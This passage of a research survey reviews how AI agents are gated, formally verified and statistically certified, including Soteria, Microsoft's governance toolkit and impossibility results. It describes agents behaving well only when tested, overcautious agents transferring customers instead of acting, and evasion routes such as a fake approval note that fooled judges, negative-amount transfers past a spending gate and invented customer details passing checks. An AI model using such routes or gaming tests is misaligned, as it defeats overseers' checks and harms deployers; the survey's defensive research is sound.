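| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

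On the shop tasks, Opus 4.6 without a guard often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the change. A plan that specified the next step largely fixed this, which no gate could have done because the agent had not proposed anything forbidden.

On Toolathlon, however, both Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it. Haiku's completion rate fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. Soteria scores higher there only because a task completed with a violation counts as a failure. Most of the Toolathlon violations involved writing a file without looking at the existing files beforehand or reading the result back afterwards, and some deployers might accept those violations to get more tasks completed.

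Verified plans alone did not make every run conform. When GPT-5.4 mini worked on the airline tasks with these plans but no gate, 80% of its runs conformed and 50% succeeded. Adding the gate raised these to 100% and 60%. He et al. did not test their gate without a plan, so it is unclear how much a plan adds to a gate with equally good rules. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor that does not use plans. Over five repeats with a smaller budget for repairing plans, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

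Planning also affects how much a task costs. In airline conversations, Soteria writes a new plan at each turn, and the cost of a task with Opus 4.6 rose from $0.32 to about $0.80. On Toolathlon, where one plan covers the whole task, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### Why the results differ

The studies get different results partly because they measure success differently. Reddy and colleagues count a task as successful if the final database is right. If an agent changed the correct booking without verifying the customer's identity, they would record a success, whereas Sah and colleagues would record an unsafe success. By the stricter count, the small models completed almost no tasks safely even without blocking, so blocking had little good work to disrupt or rescue.

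The systems also differed in how they checked actions and in what agents could do after a refusal. Sah's verifier was a small language model with incomplete instructions, while the other three systems apply fixed rules to the trace, the database or both. Sah's agents received a criticism of the rejected action and often failed to find a permitted one. Agent-C has the model generate a replacement, and Soteria provides a route that it has usually already verified.

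These results suggest that blocking has little downside when the rule is accurate and the agent can find a permitted way forward, which may mean declining the request. They are less encouraging about rules that are too strict or judges that often refuse harmless calls.

### What 100% conformance measures

He and colleagues count violations with the same formulas that Soteria's gate enforces, so a gate that works properly should score 100% whether or not the formulas match the airline's policy. Soteria's 100% is therefore good evidence that the software enforces its rules with four different models, but not that the rules are right. Agent-C's proof has the same limit, because it shows only that each call the system allows keeps the trace in line with the specification it was given.

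The search for "John Doe" shows how a formula can check less than the rule it represents. Soteria's published rule for the shop requires the agent to authenticate the user before changing an order, but its formula requires only an earlier search by email address or by name and zip code. The search need not succeed, and the details need not come from the customer. Other formulas check that the order belongs to the account the agent opened, but none checks that the account belongs to the person in the conversation. An agent could therefore invent a customer's details, change an order on the account it found, and still score 100%, though Sah and colleagues would have counted the run as a violation.

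## What can and cannot be proved about an agent

Microsoft promotes its Agent Governance Toolkit with results from its own adversarial tests, in which agents with only safety instructions in their prompts broke policy 26.67% of the time, while agents behind the toolkit did so 0.00% of the time. maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure* takes this comparison from the project's README and calls it a bold claim.

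The higher figure comes from a test with 60 prompts, 45 of them attacks and 15 valid requests. Microsoft matched the prompts to a list of ten risks that the security organisation OWASP published in December 2025. The list includes goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning, according to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026). Microsoft does not name a model in its account of the test, but the wide spread on Gray Swan's tracker suggests that the choice of model could have changed the result a great deal.

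The 26.67% shows how often a model failed to follow instructions, while the 0.00% mainly shows that a program applied its rules. If the testers counted only breaches of the rules loaded into the gate, a working gate should score zero with any model, just as Soteria's gate should always score 100% on its own formulas. If they used a separate standard, the zero is also some evidence that the rules were adequate for those attacks. A gate that blocked everything would also score 0.00%, so readers need to know how many valid requests got through.

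Siddique, who created the toolkit, acknowledges that "we're proving the policy layer works, not that the agent is safe." His example is an agent that gets permission to read a file and, in the process, triggers a second tool call that nobody authorised. The toolkit's log may not show such a problem, because it records what the agent attempted and whether the gate allowed it. In Microsoft's example, an agent calls a web service that returns outdated data. The log lists the call as allowed and executed, but the agent has not achieved its goal.

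Siddique proposes checking after each action whether the agent did what it had asked permission to do, and reducing its permissions if it did not. This would limit repeated failures but would not prevent the first one.

### Four objects of proof

A proof could rule out such failures in advance, but only for the object it covers. For an agent, that object could be the gate's code, the set of rules, a plan or program the agent has written, or the model itself.

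The gate is ordinary software, and proofs about ordinary software have become much easier to produce. Verifying seL4, the core of a single operating system, took experts 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first, because nobody can prove that faulty code is correct.

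One of the new proofs covers a library for RISC-V processors. It shows that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they run as a single thread, one sequence of steps at a time. This is a much stronger guarantee than testing a sample of inputs. But a gate could meet the same standard and still enforce the wrong spending limit. A proof for a single thread also would not cover the earlier case of two 300-euro transfers that reach the gate together.

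A proof for P2, the rule that no recipient may get more than 500 euros a day, has to concern the payments themselves. Let s be the total that the gate has stored for a recipient today, and let b be the amount the bank has actually sent. The aim is to show that, after every step,

s = b and s ≤ 500.

The totals s and b are both zero at the start of the day. When the model proposes a transfer of a euros, the gate allows it only if s + a ≤ 500. If the gate allows the transfer, s and b both rise by a, so they stay equal and within the limit. If it blocks the transfer, neither changes. The two conditions therefore hold after any number of proposals, however the model chooses them.

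Writing out the proof also exposes an assumption that a tester might miss by never thinking to try a negative payment. Suppose the gate has recorded 400 euros and the model proposes a transfer of −300. The sum is 100, so the gate allows the call and stores 100, but the bank rejects the negative amount. The model can then send another 400 euros, so the recipient gets 800 that day. The proof holds only if the gate refuses negative amounts and updates its total only for payments that the bank accepts.

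A proof about a rule set shows what holds in every sequence of actions the rules permit. Sistla and colleagues proved seven such properties for Tether's file policy.

Proofs about a plan cover one piece of work. Soteria, for example, proves that no branch of a plan breaks its formulas, assuming each tool behaves as its contract describes.

The model is the hardest of the four. No published proof shows that a frontier language model will follow a rule like P1, the ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, whatever text it reads. Vassilev (2025) points out in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that a current model can accept a finite number of prompts, but far too many for any organisation to test. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for a million of them has about 10 to the power of 5,000,000 possible prompts. A proof could in principle cover them all, but it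 would need a precise definition of personal data, which nobody has.

| Object | What a proof can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Gate's code | No executed transfer breaks P2, whatever the model proposes | Whether every transfer passes through the gate |
| Rule set | Labelled secrets never leave the local network if the agent takes only permitted actions | Whether the labels and the enforcement are correct |
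| Plan | Every branch checks a booking before cancelling it | Whether the tools work as described and the agent keeps to the plan |
| Model | Little so far about the behaviour of large models | How the model responds to inputs that nobody has tested |

The deployer doesn't need a proof about the model for P2, because the proof about the gate covers every possible proposal. Proving P1 still requires proving something about a model, because the gate relies on a judge that is itself a model.

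### Why no rulebook clears every safe program

Many agents write programs as well as calling tools one at a time. An organisation might want to check each program before it runs, for instance because it will run on a machine where no gate can intercept its actions. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks whether such a check could be both safe and complete. The argument has three premises:

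1. The agent may submit any program in a general-purpose language, with no limit on running time or memory.
2. The rule concerns what the program visibly does, not what its text looks like.
3. Every approval rests on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

A checkable rulebook is a set of rules that meets the third premise. The rulebook may be any length, and the gatekeeper may read the code, run it, and take as much time as it needs.

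Suppose an agent is forbidden to open a safe. Pérez-Acle, using a construction from earlier work, considers a program that searches for a solution to a puzzle and opens the safe if, and only if, it finds one. The program therefore obeys the rule exactly when the puzzle has no solution. If there is a solution, anyone who runs the program for long enough will see it break the rule. If there is none, the program searches forever, and nobody can tell from its record that the next attempt will also fail.

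Suppose a rulebook certified every safe program and no unsafe one. Anyone could then settle any such puzzle by running the search while also looking for a certificate that the program is safe, because one of the two would eventually succeed. That would be a general method for deciding whether a program halts, which Alan Turing proved cannot exist. Any checkable rulebook must therefore either approve an unsafe program or fail to approve a safe one.

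One version of the program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote, no such number exists. The program is short and readable, and there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but certifying it as safe would amount to proving the conjecture. If somebody proves it, the gatekeeper can approve this program, but the rulebook will always miss others.

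For "never" rules, we can confirm every violation by watching, but no rulebook lets us confirm every case of compliance. For two other kinds of rule, neither violations nor compliance can be confirmed in every case. One is confidentiality, which Pérez-Acle defines as publishing the same output whichever of two secrets the program received. If one run has published a line and the other has not, the second run might still publish it later. The other is a duty to respond, such as "every customer eventually gets an answer". As with the earlier rule about confirming payments, no finite record can prove a violation, and an answer to one customer doesn't show that the next will get one.

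Pérez-Acle also concludes that a requirement can be confirmed exactly when a finite record of visible events can settle it permanently. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" qualifies, because once the program has published the statement, nothing it does later can change that. A deployer can use this when writing rules. For example, a rule that a payment script must request approval before its first transfer is easier to certify than a rule that it must never pay a fraudster.

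The safe programs that a rulebook misses need not be huge. Pérez-Acle constructs one that searches for its own certificate and opens the safe if it finds one. A rulebook that approves only safe programs can never certify this program, so the program never opens the safe and is therefore safe. Its code is about as long as the rulebook's checker plus a fixed amount, which was just under 950 characters when Pérez-Acle built such programs against four simple checkers.

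The theorem does not apply to a gate that intercepts actions, because the gate can block the call when the program tries to open the safe, without predicting whether the puzzle has a solution. Pérez-Acle classifies this as changing the program's execution instead of judging the program in advance. The impossibility result is therefore consistent with Ray's theorem that a gate can enforce rules like P2.

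### The effect of a time limit

Real systems stop programs that run too long. If a program may take at most T steps, the gatekeeper can run it in a sandbox for T steps and see whether it opens the safe. A machine can therefore answer every such question.

However, no faster check can always be right. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. It opens the safe if the checker answers "safe" with time to spare, and does nothing if the checker answers "unsafe". To be right about every program, the checker has to run for roughly the whole time limit on at least some of them, so in the worst case reading the code takes almost as long as running it. A faster checker must sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

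In a demonstration, Pérez-Acle wrote such a program against each of eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole run was right every time. The other seven, including one that simulated half the run and one that searched the code for the forbidden command, were wrong at every limit.

The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much either. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states, so after that many steps it must have stopped or begun to repeat itself. But even 100 bits allow about 10³⁰ states, and going through them all at a billion steps a second would take tens of trillions of years.

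These are worst cases, and ordinary programs seem to be much easier. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs. Running each for 32 steps missed 0.2% of them, and 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. However, even longer runs of the confidentiality test still rejected up to 0.37% of compliant programs, because these published the same endless sequence at different speeds in their two runs.

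Pérez-Acle acknowledges that random programs are a poor guide to what an agent would write. An agent's scripts usually have a purpose, and most of them probably finish quickly. But an attacker who controls the agent through an injected prompt can choose the program, and could easily delay the harmful step until after the test ends.

### Lists that are safe but incomplete

A gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly to be useful. Let P be the set of programs that the rule permits, and O the smaller set that the organisation needs its gatekeeper to approve. It is enough to find a set A such that

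O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The gatekeeper approves the programs in a set A, which includes every program the organisation needs and no forbidden one. It doesn't approve safe programs outside A, which the organisation has decided it can do without. Pérez-Acle proves that such a gatekeeper can always reach a verdict if and only if there is a suitable A for which a program can always decide whether something is a member. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, a program only needs to be able to eventually confirm each member of A.

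For the payments assistant, A could consist of scripts without loops in which every line transfers a fixed amount to a fixed recipient. The gatekeeper adds each recipient's transfers to what that recipient has already received that day, and approves the script if no total exceeds 500 euros. It would reject a script that loops through a folder of invoices and checks the limit itself, even though that script is safe. The assistant could rewrite the script as a plain list of transfers, or the deployer could send the script's payments through a gate one at a time.

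Linux already uses this approach. It lets programmers add small programs, called eBPF, to the core of the system, but only if a verifier can prove them safe. The verifier rejects all others, including some that would have been harmless. Proof-carrying code, an older technique, requires whoever supplies a program to also supply a proof that the recipient can check. This suits agents well because a model can search for a long time for a proof that a simple program then checks.

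The cruder such a list is, the more safe work it excludes. Pérez-Acle measured this on every possible system with three, four or five states. The simplest safety list admitted only systems that contained no forbidden operation anywhere. It never admitted an unsafe system, but the share of safe systems it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the systems grew. For confidentiality, the share admitted by a list that allowed no publishing fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Better lists exist for systems this small, where exact answers are possible, but these figures show why a rule that is easy to prove can be hard to work under.

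### Agents that change

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes a broader argument about AI systems that can carry out any computation and rewrite themselves. It starts from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property.

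Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier could examine every state of a single fixed machine, since real machines are finite, though the check may take impossibly long. But a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of infinitely many finite machines, and a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no procedure can confirm every rule that holds in all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself, and concludes that lasting automatic certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

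This conclusion is too broad for most deployed agents. The theorems rule out a single method that works for every system and every change, but they do not rule out a proof about one particular system and one particular change. The proof about P2 does not depend on any assumption about the model, so it remains valid if the vendor replaces the model. It would fail if the update gave the assistant another route to the bank or let it edit the gate. A deployer who wants a lasting guarantee therefore has to keep the gate, its permissions and its connections fixed, or repeat the proof whenever they change.

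### Gödel's theorem and adversarial prompts

Vassilev, who works at the US standards agency NIST, argues that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which is about the lengths of computer programs.

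The argument begins with a policy that labels some prompts as unacceptable. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can make an unacceptable prompt longer by adding harmless text, such as a question about the weather followed by an instruction to ignore it. A guardrail is modelled as a checker, a program that accepts a true statement when it gets a valid proof of it. For an unacceptable prompt x and a number n, consider the statement

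T: every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts. Suppose the checker could verify T for one of them. A short program could then search through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs until it found a prompt for which the checker verifies T, and output that prompt. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to store, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. It would then output a prompt that no program of that length can output, which is a contradiction. So the checker cannot verify T for any prompt, even though T is true of infinitely many.

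The mathematics is sound for a checker that accepts only true statements, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker cannot prove how long a program must be to output a given prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that. The proof even assumes that a program can list the unacceptable prompts, so a program can recognise them. A guardrail that accepted only ten fixed, harmless questions would resist every adversarial prompt, and the theorem would still hold for it.

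Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. In one of its two cases, short programs can output every unacceptable prompt, so T is false for all these prompts. The checker's limitation in that case is only that it cannot prove a false statement, which it should not do anyway.

Vassilev includes approval workflows and policy engines among the guardrails, so the claim is meant to cover gates that check actions. But it doesn't apply to the gate for P2. An attacker can write a prompt of any length and completely manipulate the model, but the gate reads only the recipient and the amount. It checks whether 300 + 250 is at most 500, which simple arithmetic can always settle. There are surely unprovable truths about the transfer, such as the length of the shortest program that could have produced it, but P2 doesn't depend on them.

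A gate for P1 is more exposed, because its judge has to interpret text. Here Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing than the theorem. Attackers can use metaphors, role play, unusual dialects or a gradual series of requests to make a harmful text look harmless. Vassilev's example is "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a question about history, a topic for an academic discussion or a request for help with an attack. This is good evidence that judges will keep making mistakes, but it doesn't show how often. Vassilev advises continually searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails, which makes sense whether or not perfect guardrails are possible.

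### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more ambitious programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, not only about its tool calls. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
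- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof may establish that something can never happen, or it may put an upper bound on its probability.

The main objection is that nobody can prove the world model is accurate. Let W be everything that could really happen when the system acts, M everything the world model allows for, and S everything the specification accepts. The verifier proves M ⊆ S, but the people affected by the system care about W ⊆ S. To get from M ⊆ S to W ⊆ S, they also need W ⊆ M, which means the model leaves out nothing that can happen. That is a claim about the world, so only observation can support it, and observation can't rule out every surprise.

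In an example from Microsoft, its toolkit approves a command for a warehouse robot to move to a location where a person is standing. The rule and the gate both work correctly, but the toolkit has no information about where people are. Microsoft's current plans for the project do not include robots.

Supporters of the programme can reply that the world model only has to allow for everything that might happen, not predict what will. A model for the warehouse could assume that a person may walk in any direction at up to two metres a second. The verifier would then have to prove that the robot can stop in time wherever the person goes. This is much easier than predicting the person's path. But somebody who runs at five metres a second falls outside the model, and raising the assumed speed makes the robot stop more often. The assumption also doesn't help if the robot's sensors fail to detect the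 person.

Another reply is to check the model against what happens during use. If the sensors record somebody moving faster than the model allows, the robot can switch to a simple fallback, such as standing still. This works when the mismatch is detected before any harm occurs and a safe fallback exists. A warehouse robot usually has a safe fallback, but the payments assistant has one only before it sends a transfer.

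The objection that no proof about the physical world can be unconditional seems right. But guarantees about bridges and aircraft are also conditional, because their engineers rely on models too, and an explicit world model at least lets an inspector see what to check. The approach is less promising where nobody knows how to write a model that covers the possibilities. For example, whether "the patient we discussed on Tuesday" reveals personal data depends on what the recipient remembers, so a world model for P1 would have to represent what everyone the assistant might email remembers.

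By late 2026, researchers had built small versions of this scheme for agents that work with well-defined software. Soteria matches it fairly closely, with tool contracts as the world model, formulas as the specification and Dafny as the verifier. The proofs for 123 libraries suggest that proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce, but that doesn't make it much easier to write an accurate world model. No published system has yet guaranteed a general-purpose agent's effects outside such software in this way. Microsoft is working on a more modest step, a way for deployers to add their own checks of the state of the world after each action, so that the log can record whether the action succeeded.

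## Statistical claims about behaviour

P1, the ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, depends on a fallible judge, so a deployer can at best bound how often the assistant breaks it. Deployers are also limited to such bounds when their only evidence about an agent is a set of test runs.

### What a clean test record supports

An assistant that breaks a rule in a fraction p of independent runs has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n runs without a violation. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this chance is just under 5%, so 3,000 runs without a violation support a rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, n clean runs give an upper bound of roughly 3/n, so a claim of less than one violation in a million runs needs about three million clean runs. A single violation in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.16%.

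The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent. Trajectory Labs' 720 unsuccessful injection attempts, for example, were 72 scenarios repeated ten times. Counted as 720 independent runs, they support a success rate below 0.4%. If repeats of a scenario always turn out the same way, there are effectively only 72 runs and the bound is about 4%.
- The test runs are a fair sample of the runs in actual use, including any that attackers will try to cause.
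- The deployment stays the same.
- The testers notice every violation. If they miss one in five, the 0.1% bound becomes 0.125%.
- The agent behaves in tests as it does in use.

Testers also can't reach 3,000 by counting the tool calls in 15 long runs, because each call depends on the ones before it. Bensalem and colleagues list statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, but say nobody has yet extended them to the layered agent checks proposed in their paper. Counting only whole runs avoids the problem, but a large sample then requires many more runs.

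### Missed violations and false blocks

A gate can reduce violations of P1 by blocking every email that its judge scores at or above some threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless emails. Ray uses a classical result by the statisticians Neyman and Pearson to show that, for any tolerated miss rate, the information available to the judge determines the lowest possible rate of false blocks. The gate reaches that minimum by comparing how probable the evidence would be if the email were a violation with how probable it would be if the email were harmless, and blocking when the ratio of the first to the second is high enough. No other prompt or combination of judges can do better with the same information.

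More information can raise the limit on how well a judge performs, provided the judge can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls from the AgentDojo benchmark. In each pair, one call was instructed by the user and the other by untrusted tool output, so a judge that reads only the call can't tell them apart. When the judges also saw the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call riskier 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion did so 56.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

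Developers often summarise a judge by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless action. AUC can mislead a deployer. Ray found that three judges with an AUC of about 0.81 differed visibly at low rates of false blocks. A more useful requirement would be for the judge to miss at most 5% of violations while blocking at most 10% of harmless emails.

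### A certificate from labelled violations

Ray also shows how to use conformal calibration to choose a threshold with a guarantee. Let ε be the acceptable chance that the gate lets a violation through during a run, and H the number of steps in the run.

1. Divide ε by H to get a target for each step. For a 5% risk over 20 steps, the target is 0.25%.
2. Collect n actions that people have labelled as violations, and have the judge score them.
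3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)ε/H rounded down.
4. Block every action that scores at or above the threshold.

If future violations resemble the labelled ones, a new violation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Its chance of scoring below the k-th lowest is then at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than ε/H. Over H steps, the total risk is at most ε. The certificate is valid even if the judge is poor, but the gate then has to block most harmless actions.

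With too few labelled violations, k is zero and the gate must block everything. For a single step and a 5% target, it needs at least 19 examples. With 18, even a judge that ranks every known violation above every harmless action isn't enough, because the next violation has a 1 in 19 (5.3%) chance of scoring below all 18. A run of 20 steps needs 399 examples. Ray gives another version that calibrates on whole runs and doesn't divide by H, so 19 labelled runs could be enough. Those runs must then resemble future runs as a whole.

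The certificate's 5% is an average over all the calibration samples the deployer might have drawn, so the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. With exactly 19 examples, the gate's true miss rate has about a 38% chance of exceeding 5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the deployer would need 59 examples, all of them at or above the threshold.

Ray tried the method with 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo (97 user requests and 35 attacker goals). With a 5% target for missed violations, all 23 gates blocked everything, because Ray calibrated on half the data at a time and each half had too few violations. At 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests. At 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit of 26.4% was too high to confirm that it met the target.

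The test was difficult for the judges because they were given instructions without context, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless to anyone who doesn't know who asked for them. On 60 tool calls that Ray selected, which included violations of P1, a 7-billion-parameter judge met the 10% target while blocking only 3% of harmless actions. A 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58%, and a half-billion-parameter judge blocked everything. A deployer with a good judge and enough labelled examples may therefore be able to get the certificate while blocking few harmless actions.

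### How blocking changes the agent

Those tests score fixed lists of actions, but a working agent reacts when a gate blocks it. Ray ran a small open-weight agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with injected instructions, once without a gate and once with each of two gates.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
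| 3-billion judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict gate stopped most attacks, but it also stopped most of the agent's other actions. In the 560 episodes of one group of tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

Ray then repeated 389 of the episodes with and without each gate. In 34 of them an attack succeeded only without the strict gate, and in 5 an attack succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate the counts were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a block can lead the agent to act differently, so that a different attack succeeds. Some of these cases may be ordinary variation between runs, since the number of successful attacks without a gate also changed from 45 to 38 when Ray repeated the same episodes.

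Whatever those counts are, two assistants can behave identically without a gate and get identical scores from the judge, yet respond differently when a gate blocks an email. One gives up, while the other writes a new email that may also break P1. Because their logs from before the gate was installed look the same, no analysis of such logs and scores can determine how many harmless actions a gate must block to prevent every violation, as Ray proves. To find out, a deployer has to run the agent with the gate switched on. The second assistant also weakens the certificate, because the emails it writes after the gate blocks one may not resemble the labelled violations.

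A deployer who knows how the agent responds to blocks can calculate the best gate. In Ray's small example, a blocked agent makes a second proposal, which always gets the same score. That proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first one scored high, and 2% of the time if it scored low. With the risk per run limited to 5%, the best gate that takes the first score into account when judging the second proposal blocks 0.55 harmless proposals per run on average, while the best gate with a fixed threshold blocks 1.14. Deployers usually don't know these probabilities for a real agent.

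### Attackers who can reach the judge

The certificate also assumes that nobody tampers with the text the judge reads. Let η be the most that an attacker can raise the judge's miss rate at any step. Ray proves that the risk per run is then at most

ε + Hη.

In the example with a 5% risk and 20 steps, an attacker who raises the miss rate by one percentage point raises the bound to 25%. At five points, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The deployer could compensate by lowering the target for each step to ε/H − η, but here that works only if η is below 0.25 percentage points. Ray lists proving a limit on η for reworded text as an open problem.

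Attackers can do far more than that in practice. Ray added a short note to each of the 35 attackers' goals, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Gemma-2-9B went from missing 23% of violations to missing 80%. Two Claude models missed fewer violations with the note, though this could be due to chance. Ray tried only one wording in this test, so a determined attacker could probably raise the miss rates further.

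Ray proposes that anyone who publishes results for such a gate should report:

- the policy language, the facts the gate can look up and the data it trusts;
- the target rates of missed violations and false blocks, not just the AUC;
- whether the agent can tell that the gate has blocked it, with paired runs that would reveal any change in its behaviour;
- where the labelled violations came from, why future ones should resemble them, and how much an attacker could raise the miss rate.

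### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Bhardwaj proposes a broader statistical claim, which covers an agent's whole session and allows it to break some rules briefly. An Agent Behavioral Contract lists preconditions, hard rules that the agent must never break, soft rules such as keeping a professional tone, and steps for recovering from soft violations. An agent satisfies the contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if, whenever the preconditions hold at the start:

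- with probability at least p, it obeys every hard rule at every step of the session;
- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below 1 − δ, that share recovers to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

P1 would have to be a hard rule, because a later correction can't unsend an email. Bhardwaj's argument for recovery therefore doesn't help with it. In that argument, an agent that complies with probability 99% at each step has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a violation. If recovery succeeds 95% of the time, the agent has at least a 95% chance of recovering from every violation. The second figure is higher partly because it includes sessions with violations.

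Bhardwaj also offers a bound on drift, the gradual departure of an agent from its contract. A drift score D between 0 and 1 combines the share of rules the agent is breaking with the difference between its recent mix of actions and a reference mix. Bhardwaj assumes that D changes according to

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW,

where α is the rate at which the agent drifts without correction, γ is the strength of the correction and the last term is random noise. It follows that the average of D settles at α/γ. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2, for example, it settles at 0.1. The mathematics is standard, so the bound is only as good as the assumption that agents follow the equation. Bhardwaj emphasises the condition γ > α, which keeps the average below 1, but the score can't exceed 1 by definition.

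The evidence for the equation is mixed. Bhardwaj measured drift in four models over 12-turn sessions, and the equation explained 49% to 75% of the variation. GPT-5.2's score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth. This late rise fits the equation poorly, because a score that is settling should change less and less. Twelve turns are also too few to show where the score would level off. Bhardwaj didn't calculate drift scores for agents without contracts, so the experiment can't show that contracts reduce drift.

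Contracts can be combined when one agent hands work to another. Bhardwaj sets four conditions:

- The first agent's output has the type the second expects.
- That output, together with a check at the handoff, meets the second agent's preconditions.
- The first agent's rules permit nothing that the second agent's rules forbid.
- The first agent's recovery steps leave the work in a state the second can accept.

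When one agent passes its output to another, their success probabilities multiply if the second agent's success doesn't depend on how the first produced a valid output. A chain of five agents that each succeed 95% of the time, with handoffs that succeed 98% of the time, succeeds at least 71% of the time.

Bhardwaj warns that this figure is too optimistic when the agents share a model and may fail together. Bensalem and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for their own layered design. Their reasoning seems right for a chain that fails whenever any link fails, because failures that coincide spoil fewer runs than the same number spread across different runs. But a shared weakness is more dangerous when one agent is meant to catch another's mistakes. A deployer who doesn't know how the failures are related can add up the failure rates instead, which guarantees a success rate of at least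 67%.

Bhardwaj first tested the monitoring software on 200 artificial traces, where it found every labelled violation, which shows that it applies contracts as written. In the main live test, seven models acted as financial advisers in 60 sessions each. In half the sessions, the prompt contained the contract's rules, and the software had the model try again after a soft violation but only logged a hard one. In the other half, the model got neither the rules nor the retries. GPT-4o-mini judged every session.

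Average compliance with hard rules was 97.3% with contracts and 96.1% without. Since the software didn't block hard violations, the small gain probably came from putting the rules in the prompt. These averages don't estimate p, the chance that a whole session has no hard violation. For example, Mistral Large 3 scored 88.2% with a contract while averaging more than four hard violations per session.

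The results for soft rules are harder to interpret. The judge found 6.15 soft violations per session with contracts and 0.10 without. Bhardwaj argues that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise be missed, and Bensalem and colleagues repeat this interpretation. But according to Bhardwaj, the same evaluator applied the same rules to both sets of sessions, so it should have found violations equally well in both. The gap could mean that agents with contracts broke the soft rules about 60 times as often, or that the two sets were scored differently in some unnoticed way. Either way, the result isn't evidence that contracts improve compliance with soft rules.

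### Agents that recognise a test

All these estimates fail if the agent behaves well only when someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that tests of behaviour can't rule this out if the testers observe a finite set of situations, the agent can respond to clues that it is in a test, and some other possible agent would act identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. Both agents would then produce each test result with the same probability, so no analysis of the results could tell them apart. The third condition assumes most of the conclusion, and the proof doesn't establish how likely such an agent is.

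A simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows how misleading test results could be. Agents crossed a grid containing lava, with guardrails that were always visible in the tests but only half the time in use. One agent always avoided the lava, while another took risky shortcuts when it saw few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%, which would have supported a claim that the second agent's failure rate was below 0.02%. In use, the first agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

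One objection is that training favours simple behaviour and so is unlikely to produce an agent with a separate mode for tests. In response, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model on about 1,500 examples to answer "refuse" when its instructions described an evaluation and "comply" when they described deployment. It did so every time on new prompts. This shows that such a switch is easy to teach, but not that ordinary training produces one. The switch was also fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model gave the intended answer in only 15.9% of cases and neither answer in two thirds.

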